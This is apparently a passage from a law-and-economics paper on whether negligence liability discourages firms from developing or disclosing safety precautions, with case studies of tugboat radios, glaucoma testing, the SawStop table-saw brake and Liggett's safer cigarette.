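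An inventor that does not carry on the dangerous activity has no compliance cost to recover, so it profits from its first licence. Under negligence, firms buy licences to meet the standard of care. Careful firms owe no damages, so they would otherwise have no reason to buy. In this example a strictly liable firm would also pay at most $1 million for a licence, because the precaution saves it $2 million in damages and costs $1 million to operate. The outside inventor therefore does equally well under either rule. SawStop, the table-saw brake discussed in section 5, is the obvious case to compare with this prediction.

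These figures assume that courts treat the royalty as part of the burden of the precaution, even though to society it is only a transfer between firms. A court that ignored the royalty would require the precaution however much the inventor charged. A rival facing $3 million in expected damages for refusing would then pay a royalty of up to $2 million. That is twice what the precaution is worth to society after subtracting its running cost, so the inventor's reward would be too large rather than too small.

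Endres and Friehe (2012), in *Market Power in the Eco-industry*, consider a related problem, in which polluters buy their cleaning from suppliers with market power. Under strict liability, polluters choose the wrong amount of cleaning, presumably because the suppliers' mark-up discourages them from buying enough. When negligence law sets a separate standard for each firm, polluters clean up the right amount for their output but produce the wrong amount. With one standard for the whole industry, most firms choose the wrong amount of both cleaning and output.

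A patent helps only an innovator that can enforce it. If rivals can design around it, the royalty falls, just as the threat of imitation limited the price of a licence in Jacob's model. Patenting also means describing the invention in public, where plaintiffs' lawyers can find it. An innovator that patents its invention therefore cannot count on courts not knowing about it, and has to decide early whether it expects to earn more from royalties than it would save by keeping the invention secret.

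### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have long recognised that a firm may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. An innovator may therefore want a higher standard, whereas the argument so far treats it as a burden to avoid. Salop and Scheffman developed this idea in the 1980s, and *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) applies it to research on cleaner technology.

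In Puller's model, a regulator announces a standard and firms do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator sees the results and can change the standard before the firms compete for customers. Research lowers a firm's own compliance costs, but it also leads the regulator to raise the standard, which Puller calls the "ratchet" effect. The higher standard benefits the innovator by raising rivals' costs. However, the innovator has to pay for the research, and some of the results may leak to rivals and lower their costs.

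A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so only the ratchet effect applies. Puller solves the model numerically for a monopolist and for two identical firms, and compares a regulator that can commit to its first standard with one that cannot.

| Industry | Ideal research | Research with commitment | Research without commitment | Share of possible welfare gain achieved without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
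| One firm | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 99% |

In the model, a monopolist does no research if the standard of care will rise to match its discoveries. Two competitors do most of the research they should, because if one held back, the other could innovate and raise the standard to the first firm's disadvantage.

This depends on keeping the technology from the rival. In Puller's model, research without commitment falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each firm's research reaches the other, and to zero when 80% does. He concludes that a standard that follows innovation can reduce welfare where intellectual property protection is weak. Patents therefore help firms raise rivals' costs as well as earn royalties.

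A precaution has to be expensive for the rival in the right way. In the standard model of two competing producers that Puller uses, each firm's profit is proportional to

(M − 2c₁ + c₂)²

where M is the most any buyer would pay, c₁ is the firm's own cost per unit and c₂ is its rival's. A flat $1 million a year would not change these unit costs, so imposing it on the rival would not help the innovator unless it drove the rival out of business. Suppose instead that the precaution adds a tenth of M to the cost of each unit, that the firms have no other unit costs, and that each would earn a profit of 100 without it.

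If the innovator alone has to use the precaution, its profit falls to 64 and the rival's rises to 121. If both have to use it, each earns 81. An innovator that already has to use the precaution therefore gains 17 by publishing it. But an innovator that could escape the duty by keeping the precaution secret would lose 19 by publishing, even though its rival would bear the same cost.

In this model, the innovator gains from a standard it could have avoided only if the standard raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. If the precaution adds 4% of M to the innovator's unit cost and 10% of M to the rival's, the innovator earns 104 and the rival 71. A patent can create that gap because the rival pays a royalty on top of the cost of the precaution, and the innovator also collects that royalty.

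Puller also finds that an innovator whose compliance costs are only slightly lower than its rival's has little reason to do more research, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive. If the gap is much larger, the innovator invests heavily and the resulting standard drives its rival out. If it is larger still, the regulator gives up regulating. Puller warns that such results are sensitive to the formulas he chose.

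A court deciding whether one firm was careful has little reason to lower the standard to protect competition, so that check on the innovator would be weaker in a negligence suit. But while a firm can lobby a regulator to require its precaution across the industry, it can influence courts only indirectly, by publishing evidence or by making the precaution so common that omitting it looks careless.

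### Firms that asked for stricter rules

Puller's examples all come from regulation. The best documented is Unocal, an oil company that researched cleaner gasoline in the late 1980s and applied for its first patent in December 1990. In June 1991 it gave California's air regulator results from its studies, which indicated that refiners could cut emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline, but it did not mention the patent application. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with critical parts of the application. Unocal announced its patent in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect, and courts allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

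Unocal published the fact that its precaution worked but kept legal control over its use, so a model in which firms simply choose between secrecy and publication would not describe its behavior. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2003 complaint that Unocal had misled the regulator by concealing its plans for the patent.

DuPont's motives are less certain. It spent more than $400 million developing substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on them. Smaller manufacturers were far behind in developing substitutes. Puller reports analysts' claims that DuPont hoped to win back market share, but its support for the limits is also consistent with mainly wanting to protect the ozone layer. Whirlpool developed efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. Puller quotes an executive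 at Maytag about Whirlpool's motives, but Maytag was a competitor with an obvious interest in the dispute.

*For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models when firms seek stricter health and safety standards for their own products. It finds that firms obtain these standards by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. A firm may therefore publish safety research to raise the standard, even though, according to the standard-raising argument, firms try to avoid raising it.

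Puller also describes industries in which firms seem to have held research back. Analysts have claimed that American car manufacturers deliberately slowed their work on emission controls in the 1970s, and that this delayed stricter standards for several years. Joint research can make such restraint easier if all the work goes through one venture. Puller's model suggests that the danger is smaller when members can also do their own research. For example, car manufacturers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner gasoline in 1989, but Unocal continued its own research.

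### When to expect secrecy, licensing or publication

The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they describe firms in different positions. The table shows what each position implies for a precaution that would raise a careful firm's costs.

| Innovator's position | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Courts count only public knowledge, and rivals would face similar costs | Secrecy | Publishing adds to the innovator's costs and gives it no lasting advantage |
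| Courts count the innovator's own knowledge, and the precaution raises unit costs | Publication | The innovator pays anyway and wants its competitors to pay too |
| The innovator has a strong patent and many rivals | Licensing, with support for a stricter standard | Royalties exceed its own compliance cost |
| The innovator can comply far more cheaply than its rivals | Publication of evidence that the precaution works, but not of how to do it cheaply | The standard costs rivals much more |
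| The inventor does not carry on the dangerous activity | Licensing | It earns royalties and has no compliance cost |

An innovation that only makes an already required precaution cheaper fits none of these rows. It gives the firm a cost advantage, which the firm would lose by publishing the method and could sell by licensing it. If the firm keeps the method secret, ordinary competition explains the secrecy without negligence law.

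Neither theory easily explains why a firm would give away an unpatented precaution that courts would never have faulted it for omitting. The firm takes on a cost it could have avoided, earns no royalties, and gains on its rivals only if the precaution is much more expensive for them. It must have some other motive, such as attracting customers who value safety or preventing an accident at a rival from damaging the whole industry.

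## What courts do when a better precaution appears

The economic models treat the standard of care as a level that somebody sets, either before or after firms do their research. Judges and juries set it less deliberately, by deciding whether one defendant was careless on one occasion, and other firms then work out what the decision means for them. American courts have demanded precautions that an industry had not adopted, and the best-known examples are radios on tugboats and eye tests for younger patients.

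### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather about midnight on 8 March. A gale rose the next morning off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge and its cargo. Radio bulletins from Arlington had predicted strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater. The crews of the two tugs missed the bulletins because their radios, which belonged to them rather than to the tugs' owner, were out of order.

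In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held the owner of tugs without working radios liable. The court formally found the tugs "unseaworthy", but *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) explains that this meant the owner had equipped them negligently. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, observed that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Only one towing line supplied radios to its tugs, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must have the last word on which precautions are required.

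Lawyers usually quote that sentence, but Hand went on to give a narrower reason. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so the industry had no settled custom, and he sided with the owners of those that did. On this reasoning, a precaution becomes obligatory once a few firms have adopted it. Their adoption is evidence against the other firms, so a firm that wants to keep the standard low has a reason not to adopt early.

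Later scholars doubted Hand's facts. Hemel reports that William Landes, Richard Posner and Richard Epstein concluded from the case record that at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Hand may have been counting only the radios that owners supplied. But if nearly every tug had a radio, the court was enforcing what the industry already did, and the case is poor evidence that courts require more than custom does.

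Landes and Posner also objected that the tugs' customers would have paid for a device that saved far more than it cost, so its absence would suggest it wasn't worth having. As a judge, Posner used this argument in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993). He accepted that custom is no defence when a firm injures strangers, but thought courts should mostly hold firms to customary care when the victims are their customers. If other courts follow him, innovation will affect the standard of care most where strangers bear the risk, which is also where careful firms gain least from better precautions.

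Hemel defends Hand with an example in which a radio costs 7 and a tug without one has expected losses of 10. The radio might reduce those losses by 9 or by only 1, with equal probability. Its expected benefit is therefore 5, and the owner does not buy it. An investigation costing 2 would show which figure is right, but it would lower the owner's other expected costs by only 1, from 10 to 9, so the owner does not investigate either. Three owners could profitably share one investigation, but each would rather wait for another to pay. A lawsuit gives both sides a reason to find the answer, and the whole industry can then learn it from the published judgment. On this account, a firm that avoids research cannot rely on everyone else staying ignorant, but the answer emerges only after someone has suffered an accident.

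### An eye test for younger patients

Barbara Helling began seeing two ophthalmologists in 1959 for short-sightedness. In 1968, when she was 32, one of them tested the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, which she had probably had for at least ten years. By then she had lost almost all her peripheral vision. In her lawsuit, experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with 2% or 3% of older patients.

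The jury found for the doctors, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the judgment and held them negligent as a matter of law. Citing *The T.J. Hooper*, the court reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and could have saved Helling's sight.

The court didn't state the test's cost or apply the Hand formula. At one case in 25,000, a hypothetical $10 test would cost $250,000 for each patient it identified, before any repeat tests or follow-up of false alarms. That might be worth spending to save someone's sight, but the court didn't show that it was. Three justices thought the decision came close to strict liability, because the doctors had acted reasonably by the standards of their specialty.

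*Helling* is a stronger example than *The T.J. Hooper* of a court overruling custom, because nobody disputed what the custom was. But ophthalmologists already had the instrument and used it on older patients, so the case did not involve an innovation.

It was also unusual. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, explains that courts ordinarily treat professional custom as the standard of care in medicine, reasoning that lay people cannot judge technical decisions. He describes exceptions for cases where an expert testifies that the custom itself is inadequate and cases where the mistake is obvious to anyone, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient.

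Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to overturn *Helling*. It required a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court held that the *Helling* rule had survived. The patient had a borderline eye pressure reading, and her doctor omitted two further tests that were cheap and free of risk. She became functionally blind. The statute's wording allowed the court's interpretation, since doctors may possess learning that they do not customarily apply.

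### Proving that a precaution was available

A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant could have taken a particular precaution and that it was worth its cost. A competitor's use of that precaution is good evidence of both. Henderson (2016), in *Tort vs. Technology*, notes that a plaintiff's best proof that a safeguard was feasible may be that others in the industry use it.

If no competitor uses the precaution, the plaintiff needs an expert to explain how it would have worked. Such testimony is harder to introduce when the precaution is new, because many state courts apply the *Frye* rule, which excludes expert testimony that falls outside the scientific or technical consensus. Parchomovsky and Stein criticise the rule because it stops innovators from defending new methods in court. But it also stops plaintiffs from using a new method to show that a defendant who followed conventional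 practice was careless, so the standard of care rises more slowly.

A defendant's own documents can be persuasive evidence that it should have taken a precaution. In American courts, a plaintiff can demand relevant documents from the defendant and question its employees under oath. A test report may show that the precaution worked, and a budget may show what it would have cost. A firm that studied a precaution and rejected it may have written down the figures needed to apply the Hand formula.

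In a product case, the plaintiff points to a safer design, which lawyers call a reasonable alternative design, and the jury compares it with the manufacturer's. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) gives the example of a lawnmower without a safety guard. The jury weighs the injuries the mower may cause against its lower price, lighter weight and easier handling. Many lawyers regard this as the same test as negligence, though Rothstein and Coleman disagree. Whichever view is right, a firm that develops a new guard gives plaintiffs an alternative design to cite against every mower without one. The plaintiff does not have to find a competitor that sells the safer design, as *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, the table-saw case in section 5, illustrates.

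### The date that counts

Courts judge a defendant by what was possible and foreseeable when it acted, or, for a product's design, usually when it sold the product. Henderson stresses that American courts refuse to find negligence based on knowledge that emerged only after that time, even if it was available by trial. He concludes that tort law accommodates innovation, because a firm that launches a new technology is not liable for dangers that nobody could have known about.

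That reassures a firm worried about hidden dangers in a new product more than a firm worried about a new precaution. The precaution cannot make the firm's past conduct negligent, but it can make it negligent to continue the same conduct.

How soon a firm must pay for a better precaution depends on its business. A towing company needs the radio for its next voyage. A manufacturer needs the new guard only on machines it has yet to sell, because American courts seldom require it to refit machines that were reasonably safe when sold, though they may require a warning. The yearly figures in section 1 therefore probably overstate the standard-raising effect for a manufacturer with many old products in use. If a firm keeps control of its products after sale, for instance through software updates, courts may judge their safety as of a later date, as they can under the EU Product Liability Directive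 (section 7).

Judges do not always distinguish between the precautions available at the time of the accident and those available when they decide the case. In 1932, Hand wrote that a tug owner could "now" buy a good radio cheaply, although the storm in the case was in 1928.

### What happens to a secret precaution

A firm that knows more than the rest of its industry has to use what it knows. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats exceptional knowledge as one of the circumstances that determine whether someone took reasonable care. In *Helling*, the Supreme Court of Washington remarked that doctors with greater knowledge than other ophthalmologists would owe a higher duty. Section 3 compared two assumptions, and these authorities put the law closer to the one under which courts count the innovator's private knowledge.

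In practice, however, the plaintiff has to find out about the precaution. Suppose a firm discovers the $1 million precaution from section 1, which cuts expected harm from $3 million a year to $1 million, but neither uses nor publishes it. Let q be the probability that a plaintiff obtains the evidence. The firm's expected damages are then $3 million × q, so leaving the precaution unused saves it money if q is below one third. If courts charge only for the accidents that the precaution would have prevented, expected damages are $2 million × q, and the threshold rises to one half. Courts can also add punitive damages when a defendant knowingly disregarded a danger. If these doubled the $3 million, the threshold would fall to one sixth.

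The table shows how the rules apply to an innovator that carries on the dangerous activity itself.

| What the innovator does | Its own legal position | Its rivals' legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the precaution and publishes it | Meets the standard | Plaintiffs can cite the precaution against them |
| Uses it but keeps it secret | Meets the standard | Unchanged until someone else finds or reveals it |
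| Keeps it secret and unused | Negligent, if a plaintiff can prove what it knew | Unchanged until someone else finds or reveals it |
| Never looks for it | Negligent only if a careful firm would have found it | Unchanged until someone else finds or reveals it |

The superior-knowledge rule does not require a firm to tell its rivals what it has found. They may not learn of it from a lawsuit either, because courts often order lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential and most suits settle before trial.

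Avoiding research into better precautions best protects a firm from liability when nobody else is doing that research. American courts expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, so ignorance of published research is a poor defence.

### When custom penalises the innovator

Parchomovsky and Stein argue that custom penalises innovators, partly because of how courts infer negligence. They say that courts presume negligence when a firm departs from its industry's safety customs. Under another rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer negligence from an unusual accident involving something under the defendant's control. Conventional precautions help a defendant rebut that inference, but a new technology may not.

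They expect liability to deter firms mainly from selling or using inventions, because research alone exposes a firm to little liability. The result would be a stock of inventions, some patented, that nobody uses. They also expect firms to prefer small improvements on conventional technology to breakthroughs, though a large enough improvement may still be worth the risk.

Their example of an imaginary doctor shows how this differs from the standard-raising effect. The doctor's new way of stabilising patients injures 2% of them, while the customary way injures 5%. Suppose that each method treats 1,000 patients and that each injury costs $1 million.

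| How the court decides | Damages with the customary method | Damages with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| By custom | $0 | $20 million |
| By costs and benefits, once the new method is known | $50 million, or $30 million if only the avoidable injuries count | $0 |

A court that follows custom penalises the innovator, while a court that weighs costs and benefits penalises doctors who don't switch. In the original example, both methods cost the same, so doctors lose nothing when the standard rises and have no reason to regret the invention. Now suppose the new method costs an extra $10,000 per patient. It is still worth using, because it prevents $30 million of harm for $10 million. But if the court weighs costs and benefits, careful doctors go from paying nothing to paying $10 million, which is the standard-raising effect.

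The two theories conflict over how quickly courts respond. If judges wait for custom to change, a firm has little reason to fear that its discovery will soon be required, but good reason to fear being the first to use it. If judges respond at once, the reverse is true. An innovator could also suffer both harms, first being penalized for departing from custom and later, once the precaution is widespread, having to pay for it every year.

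The legal risk of adopting a new precaution depends largely on whether it replaces a customary one. A doctor who uses a new treatment instead of the usual one departs from custom, and a patient who is hurt can cite that departure as evidence of negligence. A tug owner who installs a radio still does everything that other tug owners do, and can hardly be negligent for doing more. Parchomovsky and Stein's argument therefore applies best to precautions that replace customary ones, and the standard-raising argument to precautions that add to them.

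Henderson doubts both Parchomovsky and Stein's diagnosis and their proposal to exclude evidence of custom. He points out that, under the general rule, custom already does not settle what is reasonable, and that an innovator may want to introduce the custom to show how much safer its own method is. Parchomovsky and Stein's alternative proposal, to give innovations the same status as custom, would protect the innovator. But if failing to use the innovation also counted against other firms, the proposal would immediately raise the standard for the rest of the industry.

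There is some evidence from medicine, where custom usually is the standard, that the choice of custom affects behaviour. According to Geistfeld (2015), in *Does Tort Law Stifle Innovative Medical Treatments?*, Michael Frakes and others found that local surgery rates moved towards the national rate after states began judging doctors by national standards instead of local custom. This supports Parchomovsky and Stein's premise that doctors follow whatever practice protects them from liability. It does not show that doctors reject better treatments, because the national practice was not necessarily better or newer.

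Custom can also raise the standard of care. Henderson describes James Gibson's theory that doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, the tests become customary, and doctors then have to order even more to stay protected. In this theory, the standard rises without any innovation, and each doctor's caution adds to other doctors' costs.

### Later improvements as evidence

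Under Rule 407 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made that injury less likely. The rule addresses the worry that improving a product after an accident might look like an admission that the old version was unsafe.

The committee that drafted Rule 407 gave two reasons for it. The first is that an improvement is weak evidence of earlier fault. As the English judge Baron Bramwell said in 1869, the world getting wiser does not prove that it was foolish before. The second, to which the committee gave more weight, is that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them. American lawmakers therefore took seriously the possibility that liability deters improvements, but the committee offered no evidence of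 how often this happens. Firms also have a reason to make improvements, because a firm that leaves a known danger in place after one accident risks paying for the next.

The rule has limits. A plaintiff may use a later improvement for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing who controlled the site of an accident. If the defendant disputes that the precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may also use the improvement to show that it was. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), for example, a federal appeals court allowed evidence that Boeing had modified an alternator shaft after a crash. A defendant can usually keep the improvement out on this ground by conceding feasibility, but it then has to argue that the precaution wasn't worth taking. Courts also disagree about whether the rule covers a firm's internal investigation of an accident, which may contain the first description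 of a better precaution.

Rule 407 gives a firm less protection if it improves a product before anyone is hurt than if it waits until afterwards. The rule covers only measures that the firm takes after the plaintiff's injury, as a 1997 amendment made clear. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine in 2020 and starts fitting a guard to new machines in 2022. If the old machine injures someone in 2021, Rule 407 keeps the guard out of evidence unless an exception applies. If it injures someone in 2023, the rule does not apply and the jury can hear about the guard, although the manufacturer can still argue that nobody knew how to build it in 2020.

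In *The Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407*, Richardson treated this restriction as a problem with the amendment. A 2006 committee comment published by the Minnesota Legislature nevertheless adopts the same restriction for state courts. Texas goes further in one respect, because *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* admits a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer of a product defect as proof of the defect. Telling customers about a danger can therefore create evidence that quietly fixing it would not.

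Federal courts have also generally allowed evidence of improvements made by someone outside the lawsuit, because using that evidence against the defendant does not punish whoever made the improvement. If one manufacturer adds a guard after an accident involving a competitor's machine, the injured person can offer the guard as evidence against the competitor. The manufacturer that added the guard can expect its rivals' improvements to be used against it in the same way.

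Even without these gaps, Rule 407 would leave most of the standard-raising effect in place, because it only limits the use of a new precaution as evidence about an accident that has already happened. A careful firm would still have to spend $1 million a year on the precaution from then on.

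## Documented cases of safety technology held back or given away

Firms seldom have to explain why they did not adopt a precaution that works. American table-saw manufacturers had to give at least some of their reasons, because the inventor of a safety brake they had turned down testified against them in injury cases, and his company later sued them.

### A brake for table saws

The blade of a table saw sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. According to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the device detects the body electrically, and a brake then stops the blade while the mechanism drops it below the table. If all goes well, the user gets only a small nick.

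Gass founded SawStop to market the device. The Fourth Circuit's appeal decision in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015) recounts the company's allegations that it showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and asked manufacturers for a royalty of about 8% of wholesale prices. SawStop alleged that several manufacturers studied the device, with positive results, that Ryobi's lawyer wanted to adopt it as fast as possible, and that a Black & Decker employee told Gass a licence was "inevitable".

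No licence took effect. The table combines SawStop's account with details from the trial court's 2014 decision in the same case, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc* (Eastern District of Virginia).

| Manufacturer | How far the talks went | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ryobi | Signed a licence in January 2002 at 3%, rising to between 5% and 8% | SawStop asked for a correction to the wording, and Ryobi stopped replying |
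| Emerson | Sent a draft licence around September 2001 | Emerson broke off talks, for reasons SawStop called pretexts |
| Black & Decker | Offered 1% between April and June 2002, if SawStop accepted liability for various risks | SawStop did not consider the offer serious |
| Bosch | Expressed interest | Talks ended in September 2001 and resumed several years later |

### The alleged agreement of October 2001

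SawStop claims that the manufacturers met separately at the October 2001 meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would, and then chose none. If one major manufacturer sold saws with the brake, injured users could cite those saws as evidence against the other manufacturers. As long as none did, they could all keep telling juries that the brake was impractical.

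Invented numbers can illustrate why this might appeal to them. Suppose each manufacturer would pay $1.5 million a year for the brake and its royalty, and would owe $3 million a year in damages if every injured user won. While no major manufacturer has adopted the brake, users win one case in five, so each firm expects to pay $0.6 million. After one adopts it, users win four cases in five against the rest, who then expect to pay $2.4 million. No firm wants to adopt first, because the brake costs $0.9 million more than it saves in damages. Once one does, the others have to follow to avoid the higher damages, and every firm ends up $0.9 million a year worse off.

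These numbers give the manufacturers a motive to agree to refuse a licence, but each might refuse on its own for the same reason. A pact would matter only if one of them was otherwise tempted to take a licence, perhaps because customers would pay extra for a safer saw. The numbers also qualify section 3's prediction that an outside inventor profits from its first licence, because until somebody buys one, courts may not treat the precaution as part of the standard of care.

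There is some evidence that the manufacturers' lawyers thought this way. *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), a later Fourth Circuit ruling in the dispute, describes a talk that Daniel Lanier of Black & Decker gave at a Defense Research Institute meeting in February 2001. He discussed how injured users' lawyers might get SawStop into evidence and how defence lawyers might keep it out. David Fanning, a SawStop executive with a stake in the dispute, was in the audience and understood the message to be that the industry could argue the brake wasn't viable as long as nobody adopted it. According to the complaint, Black & Decker's lawyer also thought liability would shrink if nobody used the brake for a couple of years.

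SawStop relied most heavily on the testimony of David Peot, a retired Ryobi engineer, in an injury case in 2010. He agreed that manufacturers without the brake could have been in legal trouble if a major competitor had adopted it. But the Eastern District of Virginia found that elsewhere in his testimony he had disputed the suggestion that the manufacturers would not use Gass's technology. He said they had planned a joint project to use whatever worked best.

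Documents that SawStop obtained during the lawsuit partly support Peot. They indicate that the association's members voted in 2001 to pool their test data and develop their own finger-sensing technology. Several manufacturers announced a joint venture to do this in 2003, though SawStop called it a smokescreen and said it produced nothing. Agreeing to build a competing brake doesn't amount to agreeing to refuse SawStop's, and the manufacturers could have wanted to avoid paying SawStop a royalty regardless of their views on liability.

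The timing of the failed talks is also ambiguous. In the trial court's account, Bosch's talks ended a month before the alleged agreement, and Ryobi signed its licence three months after it. But according to the 2018 opinion, Bosch's talks collapsed at about the time Ryobi fell silent, which fits SawStop's theory better.

### What the antitrust courts decided

SawStop sued in February 2014, alleging an illegal boycott and two conspiracies to manipulate safety standards. The trial court dismissed all the claims. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against some of the manufacturers, but decided only that the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue.

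The manufacturers argued that their supposed motive made no sense. SawStop had been selling its own saws since 2004, so injured users could already point to a product with the brake, yet the manufacturers hadn't rushed to buy licences. The majority replied that SawStop's saws made up less than 1% of sales, so the manufacturers could still dismiss the brake as a fringe technology. Judge Wilkinson dissented, warning that such suits would discourage competitors from forming joint ventures and holding useful trade-association meetings, according to a law firm's account of the ruling (Patterson Belknap, 2015).

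In 2018 the Fourth Circuit ended the case because SawStop had missed the four-year deadline to sue. Its licensing talks had collapsed by June 2002. SawStop argued that it learned of the boycott only from Peot's testimony in 2010, but the court held that SawStop knew enough by December 2003, when the government published a notice of the joint venture. In a 2004 newspaper interview, Gass had also accused the manufacturers of collusion.

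SawStop never proved the boycott at trial. The 2018 opinion says at one point that the manufacturers were "colluding", but the court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to SawStop, and it expressly left open whether the manufacturers had fraudulently concealed a boycott.

### Carlos Osorio's injury

Peot gave his testimony in a case brought by Carlos Osorio, who installed hardwood floors. In April 2005 Osorio was cutting wood on a small Ryobi saw, which his employer had bought for $179, when his left hand slipped into the blade. He argued that the saw was defective because it lacked a brake like SawStop's. The jury awarded him $1.5 million, and the First Circuit upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). The jury found Osorio 35% at fault, but this did not reduce his damages because the jury had also found Ryobi liable for breach of implied warranty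 as well as negligence.

Gass testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Ryobi replied that the brake would make a saw heavier, larger and much more expensive, and that Osorio was really attacking the whole category of cheap portable saws. Under questioning, Gass conceded that wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger the brake by mistake. The two sides also disputed whether such a small saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade.

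The First Circuit left these trade-offs to the jury. It held that under Massachusetts law, Osorio did not have to prove that the brake was worth its cost, and his case did not fail merely because other manufacturers weren't using it. Keeping a precaution off the market therefore does not guarantee that courts will ignore it, though doing so may still help a manufacturer persuade a jury.

The case also shows why customers may not pay more for a safer saw even when they can see the difference. Osorio risked his hand on a saw his employer had chosen. An employer that paid an extra $150 for a safer one might get some of the benefit through lower insurance or compensation costs, but probably not all of it.

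### Why the brake is still not required

In December 2002 Gass also asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that sets safety standards, to require SawStop's brake on every table saw. A panel that included manufacturers' employees rejected the proposal in February 2003. Gass's position resembled Unocal's in section 3, since he wanted a stricter standard that competitors could meet by paying to use his patents.

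The federal government came closer to a requirement. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), CPSC began work on a table-saw rule in October 2011. In May 2017 it proposed limiting the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approaches the blade at one metre per second. It published a further proposal in November 2023, but withdrew it on 29 September 2025 and does not intend to issue a final rule. Any future table-saw rule would require a new proposal.

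CPSC announced that it was withdrawing the table-saw rule along with several others. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said rules that "impose unnecessary costs, and reduce competition" were no longer priorities. The Federal Trade Commission had urged the agency to drop the table-saw rule, objecting that it would force manufacturers to use one company's patented technology.

The proposed rule specified a result rather than a particular device, so in principle a manufacturer could have met it without SawStop's technology. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that SawStop's patents were broad enough to block alternatives. In May 2024, SawStop had sued Felder, whose technology CPSC had cited as one such alternative. The institute represents the companies SawStop accused, but the lawsuit gives some support to its objection.

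### How much the fear of liability explains

The evidence that liability worried some table-saw manufacturers is moderately strong. Lanier spoke before most of the licensing negotiations failed, and Peot had worked for one of the manufacturers. The evidence that this worry was the deciding factor in those failures is weak.

Cost is an obvious alternative explanation. By Gass's own estimate, the brake could have raised the price of Osorio's saw by more than 80%. The royalty was probably the smaller part of the cost. Even if Ryobi had sold the saw at wholesale for $329, the original price plus $150, an 8% royalty would have been about $26.

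The brake was also new and untested in the marketplace, and SawStop itself estimated that manufacturers might not be able to fit it to every saw until 2008. At least one person in the industry worried that users would rely on it and stop using other safety features. The brake also did not prevent kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user.

The brake may still have been worth its cost. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports an estimate of 54,850 blade injuries a year in the United States, costing society more than $4 billion, or about $73,000 each. At that average, a $150 brake would be justified under the Hand formula if it prevented one injury for every 490 or so saws over their working lives. The estimate comes from a group that campaigned for the rule, and the calculation leaves out false stops and replacement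 parts. But if the estimate is roughly right, the manufacturers may have refused a worthwhile precaution simply because most of the savings would go to other people.

The manufacturers' behaviour after 2004 also suggests that fear of liability was not their only reason for refusing licences. By 2010 SawStop was selling its own saws and a jury had held Ryobi liable for leaving out the brake. Refusing licences could then do much less to keep the brake from being used against manufacturers in court, but they continued to refuse.

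### Liggett's experimental cigarette

In the 1970s researchers at the American cigarette company Liggett developed a cigarette called XA, which the company never sold. The researchers treated the tobacco with palladium and magnesium nitrate, and found that its condensed smoke caused fewer tumours when painted on the skin of mice.

James Mold, who helped lead the research, later testified that lawyers attended the project's meetings and collected the notes afterwards. He recalled that the lawyers worried that selling the new cigarette would incriminate Liggett for having sold untreated cigarettes. He also said that Liggett's president had told him that someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it went ahead.

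A document from Jones Day, a law firm that defended R.J. Reynolds, gives the same two reasons. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005) opens by quoting the document's statement that Liggett cancelled the product through "fear of litigation and pressure exerted by its competitors". The document adds that Liggett used its patent to keep others from using the invention. However, lawyers preparing a defence often write down the worst interpretation an opponent could give the facts, so the quoted statement may not record what Jones Day believed.

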